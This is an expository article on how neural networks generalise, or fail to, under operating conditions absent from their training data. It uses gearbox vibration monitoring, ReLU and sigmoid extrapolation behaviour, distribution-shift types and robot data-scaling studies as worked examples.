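# How neural networks perform under operating conditions absent from their training data

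## Operating conditions and the ways in which one can be unseen

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Those examples come from particular operating conditions, the settings in which a system runs. A machine may have been recorded only at certain speeds, a robot only on certain floors, or an ocean only within a certain range of temperatures. People often train a network on data from some conditions and use it in others, because the others are expensive or dangerous to record or have not happened yet.

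For example, a gearbox monitor might use sensors on the housing to record vibration and a network to label each short stretch of the recording as healthy or as one of several faults. Engineers might have recorded training data under low load at 1000, 1500 and 2000 revolutions per minute (rpm), but under high load only at 1000 rpm. The plant's operators might then want to use the monitor at other combinations of speed and load.

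At 1750 rpm and low load, the network has to interpolate because the speed lies between speeds in the training data. At 3000 rpm, it has to extrapolate because the speed lies beyond the trained range. The combination of 2000 rpm and high load is unseen because the training data contain that speed and that load, but never together.

| | 1000 rpm | 1500 rpm | 1750 rpm | 2000 rpm | 3000 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
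| Low load | trained | trained | interpolation | trained | extrapolation |
| High load | trained | unseen combination | mixed | unseen combination | mixed |

The cells marked "mixed" pair an untrained speed with a load that the engineers recorded only at 1000 rpm.

For *Multi-mode fault diagnosis datasets of gearbox under variable working conditions*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut faults into the gears and bearings of a gearbox driven by a 2.2 kW motor, and published 240 vibration recordings of 60 seconds each. They held the speed at 1000, 2000 or 3000 rpm while the load varied, and held the load at 10 or 20 newton metres while the speed varied. They did not test very high speeds, such as 30,000 rpm.

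*Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a recording of a gear with a missing tooth at 3000 rpm, which shows why changes in speed are difficult for a network. The teeth mesh about 541 times a second, which produces a peak in the vibration spectrum at that frequency. There is a smaller peak about 15 Hz to either side, a spacing that matches the rate at which the gear's shaft turns. All of these frequencies scale with speed, so at 2000 rpm the same fault would put its main peak near 360 Hz. A network that has learned to associate the fault with energy around 360 Hz will be relying on the wrong frequency at 3000 rpm. According to the paper, load mostly changes the strength of the vibration and leaves its frequencies roughly the same.

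Han and colleagues tested the difference on the same rig. They trained at two steady speeds, 1500 and 2000 rpm, then ran the network on a stream in which the speed moved from one to the other and back, passing through speeds absent from the training data. For a broken tooth, a network trained end to end reached an average accuracy of 80%. Keeping its feature extractor and retraining a simple classifier on top raised accuracy to 95%. With the speed fixed at 1000 rpm and the load moving between 15 and 20 Nm, both versions scored 100%. The accuracies cover the whole stream, including the stretches at trained speeds, so they do not isolate the errors at untrained speeds. Still, the end-to-end network made these errors on a task that required interpolation over a gap of only 500 rpm. *Multi-modal cross-domain mixed fusion model with dual disentanglement for fault diagnosis* (2025) also reports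 signs that changes of load shift the data less than changes of speed.

### What counts as inside the training range

Researchers do not agree on a name for the unseen combination. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "interpolation" for conditions within the limits of the training set. If one checks those limits variable by variable, 2000 rpm under high load passes. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call such a case "combinatorial interpolation" and place it inside the convex hull of the training conditions, the region that a rubber band stretched around them would enclose. (Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward.)

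The gearbox does not fit that second definition. Its four trained settings span a triangle when plotted as speed against load, and 2000 rpm under high load lies outside that triangle. Kirk and colleagues' own example does not fit either. They imagine training with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1, then testing with both at 0.5. That point is also outside the hull. It is safer to define an unseen combination as one whose values each occur somewhere in training but never together.

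The network's performance at high speed and high load, the combination missing from its training data, depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the recorded data. If high load adds the same amount of vibration at every speed, the three recorded combinations (slow and light, fast and light, slow and heavy) determine the fourth, but they do not if load and speed interact.

Kirk and colleagues also rank the cases by expected difficulty. Interpolation along an ordered quantity such as speed is probably easiest, followed by unseen combinations involving an unordered category, extrapolation along an ordered quantity, and extrapolation to a new category. A gearbox from a new manufacturer belongs in the last group, since manufacturers have no natural order. The ranking is a judgement, and Han and colleagues' result shows that networks can fail even at interpolation.

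### Error under trained conditions and under new ones

Some notation makes the problem more exact. Write x for the input (a stretch of vibration), y for the output the network should give (the fault), and c for the context variable, a quantity that describes the operating condition (here speed and load together). The data at a given condition follow a distribution p(x, y | c), which states how likely each pairing of vibration and fault is when the gearbox runs at c. Let e(c) be the network's expected error at that condition. Its expected error under training conditions and under deployment conditions are then two different averages of the same function:

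R_train = Σ p_train(c) · e(c)

R_deploy = Σ p_deploy(c) · e(c)

The sums run over conditions c, and p_train(c) and p_deploy(c) are the shares of training and deployment data that come from condition c. A difference between the training and deployment distributions is called a distribution shift. The new data are out-of-distribution if the two distributions differ and in-distribution otherwise.

Engineers usually check a network on held-out samples, set aside before training. If those samples come from the trained conditions, they estimate R_train but give no information about e(c) at any condition where p_train(c) is zero. Suppose the monitor has an error of 2% at each of its four trained settings, and the plant then runs the gearbox at 3000 rpm for 30% of the time and at trained settings for the rest. R_deploy is 0.7 × 2% plus 0.3 × e(3000 rpm), and the held-out test is consistent with any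 value from 1.4% to 31.4%.

The check can be even weaker if the held-out samples nearly repeat the training samples. Han and colleagues cut their signals into windows of 1024 readings and moved the window by 64 readings at a time, so neighbouring windows share about 94% of their contents. Splitting such windows at random would put near-copies of training samples in the test set. More generally, a model that predicts well while conditions stay the same may have the wrong structure for predicting after they change, as Amos Storkey points out in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009).

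### What changes in the data

Interpolation, extrapolation and unseen combination describe where the new condition lies relative to the training data. Unseen conditions also differ in which part of the relationship between x and y has changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x), the probability of each output given the input, stays the same. Suppose the monitor receives the speed as one of its inputs, and its training data cover the three speeds equally. If the plant runs mostly at 2000 rpm, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each output for a given vibration and speed does not. Storkey argues that this should make no difference to a model that has the true p(y | x), but real models fall short of that. In his example, a straight line is fitted to curved data, and the best line overall can fit poorly in the region where the new inputs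 fall. If the new inputs include 3000 rpm, no training example determines p(y | x) at that speed.

Label shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, is a change in how common each output is while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, a broken tooth sounds as it did before, but broken teeth become more or less common. Han and colleagues trained on equal numbers of samples from one healthy state and three faulty ones, so 75% of their examples were faulty. In a working plant, the share might be 1%. If a faulty gearbox is ten times as likely as a healthy one to produce a given vibration, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a fault at about 97% with the laboratory's proportions and about 9% with the plant's. If the plant's fault rate is known, this is easy to correct by keeping p(x | y) and replacing the old p(y) with the new one.

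Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). Suppose the monitor receives only vibration, and a certain strength of vibration comes from worn gears at low load but from healthy gears at high load. Moving from low to high load then changes the correct answer for the same input. Whether a change counts as concept shift therefore depends on what the engineers include in x. If they add a load sensor, x distinguishes the two cases, and the move to high load becomes a covariate shift.

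Source component shift occurs when the data come from several sources and their proportions change. If 80% of the training recordings come from one make of gearbox and 20% from another, and a new site mostly has the second make, each make behaves as before but the mixture differs. Storkey suggests that this may be the most common form of shift. In another version, each measurement is already an average over sources, as when one sensor picks up several gearboxes on a shared frame. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) identifies source component shift as a case where models that use context can have an advantage.

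These types of shift often occur together. A move to a new plant might bring higher speeds, fewer faults and a different mix of machines. It might also bring a replacement sensor with a different sensitivity, which Storkey treats as a further type of shift.

### What the new condition may contribute

Methods for coping with a new condition differ in what data they need from it. Suppose the plant plans to run at 3000 rpm. Zero-shot transfer means using the monitor at that speed without any labelled examples from it and without changing the network's weights. In few-shot adaptation, the engineers collect a handful of labelled recordings at 3000 rpm, with confirmed faults, and adjust the network to fit them. In domain adaptation, they have recordings from 3000 rpm, usually unlabelled, and train the network on these together with the labelled data from the old speeds.

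Domain generalisation trains a network without any data from the unseen condition, such as a speed of 3000 rpm. A domain is a group of data collected under one condition or at one source. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) defines the task as using several training domains, each with a different joint distribution of inputs x and outputs y, to learn a function with the smallest possible error on another domain that is unavailable during training. Domain generalisation is a way to prepare a network for zero-shot transfer, a term that describes how the network is used.

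A method with no data from the new domain has to assume that something stays constant across domains, as *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) points out. In the gearbox, this could be the relationship between the side peaks and the shaft's rotation. The side peaks' positions in hertz depend on speed, but their distance from the main peak always equals the shaft's rate of rotation. A network that learned this relationship could recognise the fault at any speed, but ordinary training doesn't force it to learn the relationship rather than the positions.

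Han and colleagues give a practical reason for working under the strictest rule. A plant can usually record a few steady conditions in advance, but the transitions between them are varied and hard to record, so data for a transition are missing when the machine enters it.

### Systems that act

A monitor only predicts, whereas a controller or robot also acts, and its actions affect what it encounters next. The standard description of such a system is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a rule that assigns rewards. The network's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

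*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) extended this to a family of processes that share the same states and actions. The context c determines which transition and reward rules apply. For a controller that sets the voltage of the gearbox's motor, the state is the shaft speed, the action is the voltage, and the context is how heavy the attached machinery is. The same voltage at the same speed accelerates the shaft less when the machinery is heavier.

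Kirk and colleagues define zero-shot transfer for this setting. A designer chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The policy trains only in the training contexts, and its score is the average total reward it collects in the test contexts. A policy with memory may still adjust its behaviour within a single test run.

Unlike a model that only predicts, a policy acting in a new context can end up in states that a well-trained policy never visits during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, showed this by training agents on 40 starting situations in a small grid world of four rooms and testing them on 40 others. Agents that explored more during training did better from the new starts than those that explored less, though their training scores were similar.

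The definition keeps the context fixed for a whole run, which suits a robot's weight better than a gearbox's speed, which can change during a run. One way around this is to use short windows of data. Han and colleagues use windows of 0.08 seconds, during which a gearbox's speed hardly changes.

### Measured, inferred or unknown

Finally, the network may or may not have access to c. Chen and colleagues measured both speed and torque. Han and colleagues had those measurements but left them out, arguing that real plants usually lack them, and *Disentangling Damage from Operational Variability* (2026) does the same with recordings from the same rig. Research on systems that act is similarly divided. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes that the policy can observe the full context. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation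 Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) notes that appending c to the state then gives an ordinary Markov decision process. Hallak and colleagues objected that this splits the states into groups with no transitions between them, which makes it harder to generalise across contexts.

When no sensor reports the context, a network may still be able to infer it. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), gravity or friction varies from run to run, and the agent must infer the current value from what has happened so far. Context that is available during training can also be unavailable in use. For example, the exact friction coefficient is known in a simulator but not when the robot operates outside it.

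Sometimes a system has too little data to infer its operating condition. Hallak and colleagues consider runs that end before the system can identify its context. They suggest choosing the policy with the best worst-case result across the possible contexts, but add that computing this policy is intractable for their kind of problem.

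## What a trained network outputs beyond its training range

An unbalanced shaft pushes on its bearings with a force that grows with the square of its speed. Suppose engineers train a network to predict this force from the speed c, measured in thousands of rpm, and choose units in which the force equals c². They have recordings for speeds between 0 and 2, and the plant's operators now want to run the shaft at 4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the gap between the predicted and recorded forces. The output at c = 4 doesn't affect that gap, so a network could fit every recording perfectly and still output any number there.

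Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) call extrapolation ill-posed for this reason in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* A trained network still outputs a specific number at c = 4. That number depends on the architecture, the training procedure and the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted inputs.

### Functions that agree only on the training range

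In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data that two very different formulas fit almost equally well. Both x² and 4^(x−1) rise from 1 at x = 1 to 4 at x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 the first gives 100 and the second 262,144. A network trained on noisy samples of x² between 1 and 2 had an average error of 1.2% in that range and 85% between 2 and 10.

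More measurements make it easier to tell two given formulas apart. Suppose the formulas typically differ by ε within the training range, and each of n measurements has random noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues proved that no method using only these data can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n · ε / 2σ) of picking the right formula, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements and a difference one tenth the size of the noise, the limit is 69%. With 10,000 measurements it is practically 100%, but there are always other formulas that differ less within the training range and still differ outside it.

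Networks can also fail when the data contain no noise. The same researchers trained a network on sin x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Its error was 0.3% inside the training range and 156% outside. When they gave an identical network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error was 0.3% in both ranges. Every point beyond π has the same sine and cosine as some point inside the training range, so the network no longer had to extrapolate. This worked only because the researchers knew the function's period. A ninth-degree polynomial matches sin x to within about 1% on the training range. If the data had come from that polynomial instead, the second network's error outside the range would have been almost 100%.

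In a related test with several periodic inputs, features with a frequency 10% too low gave a slightly smaller error than the correct ones on the training range, but about 30 times the error outside it. Choosing the model with the lowest error on data from the training range would therefore have selected the wrong one. A better check is to hold back a strip of data at the edge of the range and test on that. This method selected the right features for the sine in all 300 trials, compared with 81% for ordinary cross-validation, which tests on samples from the same range as the training data.

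A network's architecture can also affect how well it performs outside its training range. In *Generalization of Agent Behavior through Explicit Representation of Context*, Tutum, AbdulQuddos and Miikkulainen (2021) trained small networks to control simulated vehicles and a game character while quantities such as gravity or engine power varied by 10–20%. When the variation was widened to 35–75%, networks with both a memory and a part that reacts to the current situation generally did better than networks with only one of these. Enlarging the memoryless network to have as many weights as the combined network made it perform worse.

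### Straight lines from ReLU networks

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLU), which output max(0, z) for a weighted input z. Two such units are enough for a rough fit to the shaft's force:

f(c) = max(0, c) + 2 · max(0, c − 1)

Between 0 and 2, this function consists of two straight pieces that join at c = 1 and match c² at 0, 1 and 2. The second piece has slope 3 and continues without end beyond c = 2. It gives 10 at c = 4, where the true force is 16, and 28 at c = 10, where the true force is 100.

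A larger network can use more and shorter pieces:

| Distance between joints | Largest error from 0 to 2 | Output at c = 4 | Output at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 10 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 11 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 11.8 | 35.2 |
| Limit of ever shorter pieces | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| True force | | 16 | 100 |

When a network whose output is made of straight segments is trained on the curve c² up to c = 2, its error inside the training range falls with the square of the distance between the joints. Beyond c = 2, as the joints get closer together, the prediction approaches the curve's tangent at c = 2, which is 4c − 4, and the error approaches (c − 2)². Even a network that fit the training range perfectly would be wrong by 64 at c = 10.

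In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks of twelve ReLU units to fit x² between −3 and 3. Increasing the training points from 5 to 150 cut the error inside that range from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of joints in use (the points where the network's straight segments meet) rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the joints to better places.

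A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear, but it could keep bending for some distance beyond the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it usually becomes nearly linear soon after leaving the data. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale and trains in infinitesimal steps. Along any ray from the origin, the slope of this network's output approaches a constant, and the difference between them shrinks at least as fast as 1/t at distance t. They also fitted straight lines to the predictions of ordinary networks outside their training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation, whatever the network's depth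 and width.

A straight continuation is correct if the true function is straight along these rays. In the experiments, ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions well, and with suitable settings they did the same for the sum of the inputs' absolute values. They failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. Even for a linear function, the training data had to cover every direction from the origin. Errors grew when one input stayed constant in training or when some inputs had only one sign. A gearbox monitor trained at a single load has this problem because its data do not determine how the output should change with load.

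The training data must also cover every bend in the target function. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but one trained on only three of them will not reproduce the other forty-seven.

Engineers who know the relevant law can build the curved part into the network or its inputs. If they feed c² to the shaft network, it only has to learn a straight line. Xu and colleagues computed the inverse-square term for objects that attract one another by gravity and supplied it as an input. This added no information but reduced the errors for unseen masses and distances. Rescaling inputs so that data from different conditions look alike can work for the same reason.

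A network can extrapolate poorly even when the relationship it has to learn is linear. Aguilar and colleagues predicted planets' orbital periods from their distance to the star and the star's mass. They trained on 1,881 planets orbiting closer to their stars than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and tested on 481 farther out. A network using the raw values had an error of 79%. Taking logarithms makes Kepler's third law linear. Ordinary linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, but a network given the same logarithms had an error of 61%.

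### Levelling off

Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. A sigmoid unit rises from one fixed level to another, so a sum of such units must flatten out. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network to approximate x² over a range where the highest value was 9. Outside that range, its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Dakhmouche and Gorji proved that the outputs of networks with sigmoid or tanh units approach a constant exponentially fast far from the data.

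Adding together subnetworks of different depths reduced the mean squared error on the continuation of a sine from 1.172 to 0.082, and on a quadratic from 0.218 to 0.149, but raised it on a tanh curve from 0.0018 to 0.0076. The combined network still consists of sigmoid units, so its output must also level off eventually, and any gain is limited to inputs fairly close to the training range.

The GELU function, common in Transformers (the architecture behind most language models), is nearly flat on one side and rises in a nearly straight line on the other. Rocha and colleagues found that the output of a GELU network trained to fit x² still usually grows in both directions, because the fit requires some units that rise as x increases and others that rise as x decreases. At x = 200 and x = −200, their network output about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value at both points is 40,000.

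Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, can make even a ReLU network's output level off. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such operation anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output bounded, however far the input moves. Without it, the output grows without limit for some training sets. In their tests on small networks, plain networks continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while normalised networks soon flattened. Levelling off protects a controller from sending extreme voltages to a motor, but it also makes the network wrong on a linear function, which a plain ReLU network would have continued correctly.

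### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks with many inputs, mostly image classifiers. As they made the images less like the training images, for example by adding noise, the predictions became more alike and often approached a value close to the optimal constant, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. They found this pattern across eight datasets, three loss functions and two architecture families.

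For squared error, the optimal constant is the average of the training targets. If the shaft network had trained on speeds spread evenly from 0 to 2, that average would be about 1.3. For a classifier, the optimal constant assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. If a gearbox network trained on Han and colleagues' mostly faulty samples drifted to this constant, it would output a 75% chance of some fault even for a healthy gearbox.

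Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's inner layers, which respond mainly to a few directions of variation that are common in the training data. Less of an unfamiliar input lies along those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that the network adds at each layer. In the trained networks, the biases produced an output close to the optimal constant.

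The drift toward a constant output can be useful if that output is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible decision about an image. The reward was +1 for naming the right class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Guessing a class without looking would give an average reward of −3.5, so the optimal constant output favours abstaining. As the images became noisier, the network abstained more often, while a standard classifier almost never abstained.

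Some unfamiliar inputs do not move a network's predictions towards the constant. Images deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions away from it. In a network that estimated age from photographs, predictions drifted towards the constant when researchers blurred the faces, but rose when they added speckled noise. The researchers suspect the network treated the speckles as wrinkles.

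Straight-line growth and drift to a constant mostly apply to different situations. Rocha and colleagues expect growth from networks that predict an unbounded quantity from a few inputs, without normalisation. They expect drift where there are many inputs, or where normalisation or the form of the output keeps the values bounded. Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinking signals in networks without normalisation, so the drift doesn't require it.

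A network's output also depends on how the input changes. Xu and colleagues made inputs larger along a fixed direction, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly changed the pattern. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles the output, so the signal cannot fade just because the input is larger. A gearbox monitor could receive larger inputs under a higher load and a different pattern at a new speed.

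Beyond its training range, a network's output may level off or keep growing, and either can be wrong. A constant prediction may be harder to recognize as wrong than a runaway one because it looks plausible. For example, weather networks' forecasts of storm intensity can level off near that of the strongest storms in their training data.

### Spectral bias

Training also favours some functions over others among those that fit the data. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that deep networks first learn low-frequency functions, which vary slowly across the whole range of inputs. One can write the difference between the network's current function and the one it is approaching as a sum of waves. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias as the tendency for the amplitudes of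 low-frequency waves to shrink faster during training than those of high-frequency waves.

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) argues that a network will tend to settle on a slowly varying function if one fits the data. This helps with interpolation when the true function is smooth. But if the gearbox has a narrow resonance at 1750 rpm and the recordings come from 1500 and 2000 rpm, a smooth curve will fit both recordings and miss the resonance. Beyond the training range, a bias toward slow variation does not favor continuing an oscillation, and the network trained on one period of sin x flattened out.

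*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured spectral bias in image classifiers and found that changes to training that raised test accuracy tended to produce less smooth functions, with higher frequencies overall. The frequencies fell only near the examples of each class.

### What "extrapolation" means with many inputs

With one input variable, it is obvious whether a new point lies beyond the training data. With many, the usual test is whether the point lies outside the convex hull of the training points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that nearly every new point lies outside the hull above about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the dataset has more than about 2^(d/2)/d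 points, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100.

Most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes. In a 100-dimensional ball, over 99% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. Most of that outer shell lies outside the convex hull of a finite sample.

Real test images also fall inside the hull of the training images less often as the number of features grows. Balestriero and colleagues picked features at random from the 512 that a pretrained network computes from an image. With 10 features, 90% of the test images in ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull. The share dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

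Under the hull definition, a gearbox monitor that takes in 1024 readings at a time is probably extrapolating on almost every new window, even at trained speeds, where it can still be accurate. Being outside the hull of the raw inputs is therefore a poor guide to whether a prediction will be good, as Balestriero and colleagues also conclude. The word "extrapolation" is still useful for the operating condition, which often has only a few variables. A window recorded at 1750 rpm then counts as interpolation because that speed is within the trained range, even if its 1024 readings lie outside the hull.

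Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be drawn in a different space. When he compressed the activity of each network's last hidden layer into the few dimensions it uses, most test points fell inside the hull. But compression can mislead. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common dimension-reduction methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, and the resulting pictures made many corners appear to lie between others, although no corner lies in the hull of the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot also concluded that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

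It may be more useful to ask whether the training data varied in the ways that matter for the new input. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) compares inputs by how small changes in the weights would affect the network's output for each. In a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, those digits formed separate clusters under this comparison, while 5 to 9 remained mixed together. This resembles Xu and colleagues' condition that the data cover every direction.

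### A robot arm trained on small movements

An experiment on an industrial robot arm shows how large the effect can be. In *Identifying Explicit Parsimonious Piece-wise Polynomial Relationships in Industrial time-series*, Alamir and Clavel (2026) predicted the torque on each of the arm's four axes from the axes' positions, velocities and accelerations. They trained on 24,360 samples from small movements, then tested on other small movements and on about 1.6 million samples from much larger ones.

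They compared a Transformer with roughly 800,000 weights to a set of sparse polynomials, which use only a few of the possible terms. Their algorithm divides the input space into regions and assigns one polynomial to each. In this test the polynomials were linear, and a complete model for one axis had between 104 and 282 coefficients. The table gives the average absolute error divided by the average absolute torque, so a model that always output zero would score 1.

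| Axis | Transformer, small movements | Polynomials, small movements | Transformer, large movements | Polynomials, large movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.38 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.73 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 2.33 |

The Transformer and the polynomials performed about equally well on small movements. On large movements, the Transformer did worse than a constant output of zero on three of the four axes. The polynomials' errors also grew, but they stayed well below the Transformer's on axes 1 to 3. Both models failed on axis 4.

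The polynomial model, like a ReLU network, continues in straight lines outside its training data, so straight continuation alone can't explain the Transformer's failure. Alamir and Clavel credit sparsity for the difference. They argue that the laws governing machines have few terms, and that a model with few terms is more likely to match those laws and less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

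The comparison somewhat favours the polynomials. Alamir and Clavel deliberately exaggerated the difference between small and large movements, and they chose degree 1 to imitate a designer who expects the training data to be incomplete. They had used degree 3 on a six-axis arm whose test movements were as large as its training movements, and there the best networks had clearly lower errors than the polynomials on axes 4 to 6. They tried only degree 1 on the large movements, so their results do not show how much of the benefit came from sparsity and how much from avoiding higher powers, which grow quickly outside the training range.

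## How many conditions the training data must cover

The robot-arm network trained on 24,360 samples, all from small movements. Another million small movements would have enlarged the dataset without adding any large movements. Dataset size is therefore a poor measure of coverage, which is how much of the space of possible conditions the data samples and how densely. Coverage depends on the number of distinct conditions sampled and the range they span.

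The number of samples, the number of conditions and the range they span can each change while the others stay fixed. Engineers who record a gearbox at 1000 and 2000 rpm for an hour instead of a minute get sixty times as many samples from the same two conditions. If they add 1250, 1500 and 1750 rpm, they have five conditions over the same range. If they instead replace 2000 rpm with 3000 rpm, they still have two conditions, but the range and the gap between them both double. Removing the strongest storms from a weather network's training data narrows the range but hardly changes the number of samples.

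### Why more samples from the same conditions stop helping

A manufacturer wants to estimate the average vibration of one gearbox model across all the sites that use it. Vibration strength differs between sites with a variance of 1, and repeated recordings at one site differ with a variance of 4. If engineers visit m randomly chosen sites and make n recordings at each, the variance of their estimate is

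1/m + 4/(m·n)

Ten sites with 100 recordings each give a variance of 0.104. Making ten times as many recordings at the same sites lowers it only to 0.1004, because the extra recordings reduce only the second term. Spreading the original 1,000 recordings over 100 sites lowers it to 0.014.

Extra samples from a trained condition c reduce the network's error e(c) at that condition. Once that error is small, more samples from c reduce it only slightly, and the error at other conditions may not change at all.

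### Counting the combinations

Suppose the gearbox has five parameters that matter, such as speed, load, temperature, oil viscosity and bearing wear, each with ten possible levels. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. Recording each one for a minute would take about 69 days without a break.

Engineers can use far fewer conditions if they know how the parameters combine. If the effects simply add, the vibration in any condition equals a baseline value plus one correction per parameter. Each of the five parameters has nine levels besides its baseline level, so there are 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 unknown numbers. 46 well-chosen conditions are enough to determine them, such as the baseline and every condition that differs from it in one parameter. If every pair of parameters also interacts, each of the ten pairs adds 9 × 9 = 81 unknowns.

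| What the engineers assume | Unknown numbers | Conditions needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 1 + 5 × 9 | 46 |
| Every pair also interacts | 46 + 10 × 81 | 856 |
| Every group of three also interacts | 856 + 10 × 729 | 8,146 |
| Nothing | 10⁵ | 100,000 |

These minimums hold for noiseless recordings and a model that has the assumed form. An ordinary network does not have that form, so it could fit the 46 conditions and still be wrong about the other 99,954, even if the true effects add.

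As the number of parameters grows, fewer future cases fall inside the trained range on all of them. If the training data cover the central 90% of a parameter's values, and all values are equally likely, then 90% of future cases fall inside the trained range. With ten independent parameters, each covered to the same extent, about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰) fall inside all ten ranges. With fifty, the share is 0.5%, and the average case has five parameters outside their trained ranges. For 90% of cases to fall inside all fifty ranges, the training data would have to cover the central 99.8% of each parameter's values.

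The calculation can overstate the problem. The network may still be right on a case outside the range. If only three of the fifty parameters affect the output, 73% of cases are within range on those three. Real parameters are also rarely independent. Oil temperature tends to rise with load, for instance, so the two are often extreme in the same cases, and fewer cases have any extreme value.

### Robots in new rooms

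In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how much each kind of data helps a real robot. They used imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy actions people demonstrate. People used hand-held grippers to demonstrate pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat, facing forward. The researchers collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on robots.

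For one set of networks, people recorded 120 demonstrations with the same object in each of 32 environments. The researchers trained each network on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environments, using anywhere from a small fraction to all of the demonstrations from each. They tested every network five times in each of eight new environments. Testers gave points for each step of the task, scaled so that a perfect run scored 1. Networks trained on more environments scored higher, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Using all the demonstrations from each environment instead of half made almost no difference to the score.

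The networks generalized more easily to new objects than to new environments. Networks trained on eight objects in a single environment scored above 0.8 on unseen objects of the same type, and those trained on 32 objects scored above 0.9.

*HubEgo-100K* (2026) lists pouring-water scores from another test, which used up to 16 training environments with up to four objects in each. With one object per environment, the score rose from 0.14 after training in one environment to 0.74 after training in 16. With four objects in each of the 16 environments, the score was 0.73, so the additional objects and their demonstrations did not improve it.

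Lin and colleagues also looked for the point at which more demonstrations stop helping. When each environment had its own object, performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 environment-object pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per pair. They then trained a robot on two new tasks, using 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair. Four people collected the data in an afternoon. The robot folded towels in 87.5% of trials and unplugged chargers in 90% when tested in new environments with new objects.

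The gap between a network's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power of the number of pairs. Extrapolating this curve, the researchers predicted that scoring 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs. They had measured 0.93 with 32 pairs, so on this curve, halving the remaining gap takes nearly four times as many pairs. They fitted the curve to six points and did not test the prediction.

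The network also got variety from outside the 32 environments, because its image-processing part had already trained on a large collection of pictures. When the researchers instead trained that part from scratch on the robot data, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. The figure of 32 environments therefore applies to a network that starts with broad visual training, and to tasks about as hard as these.

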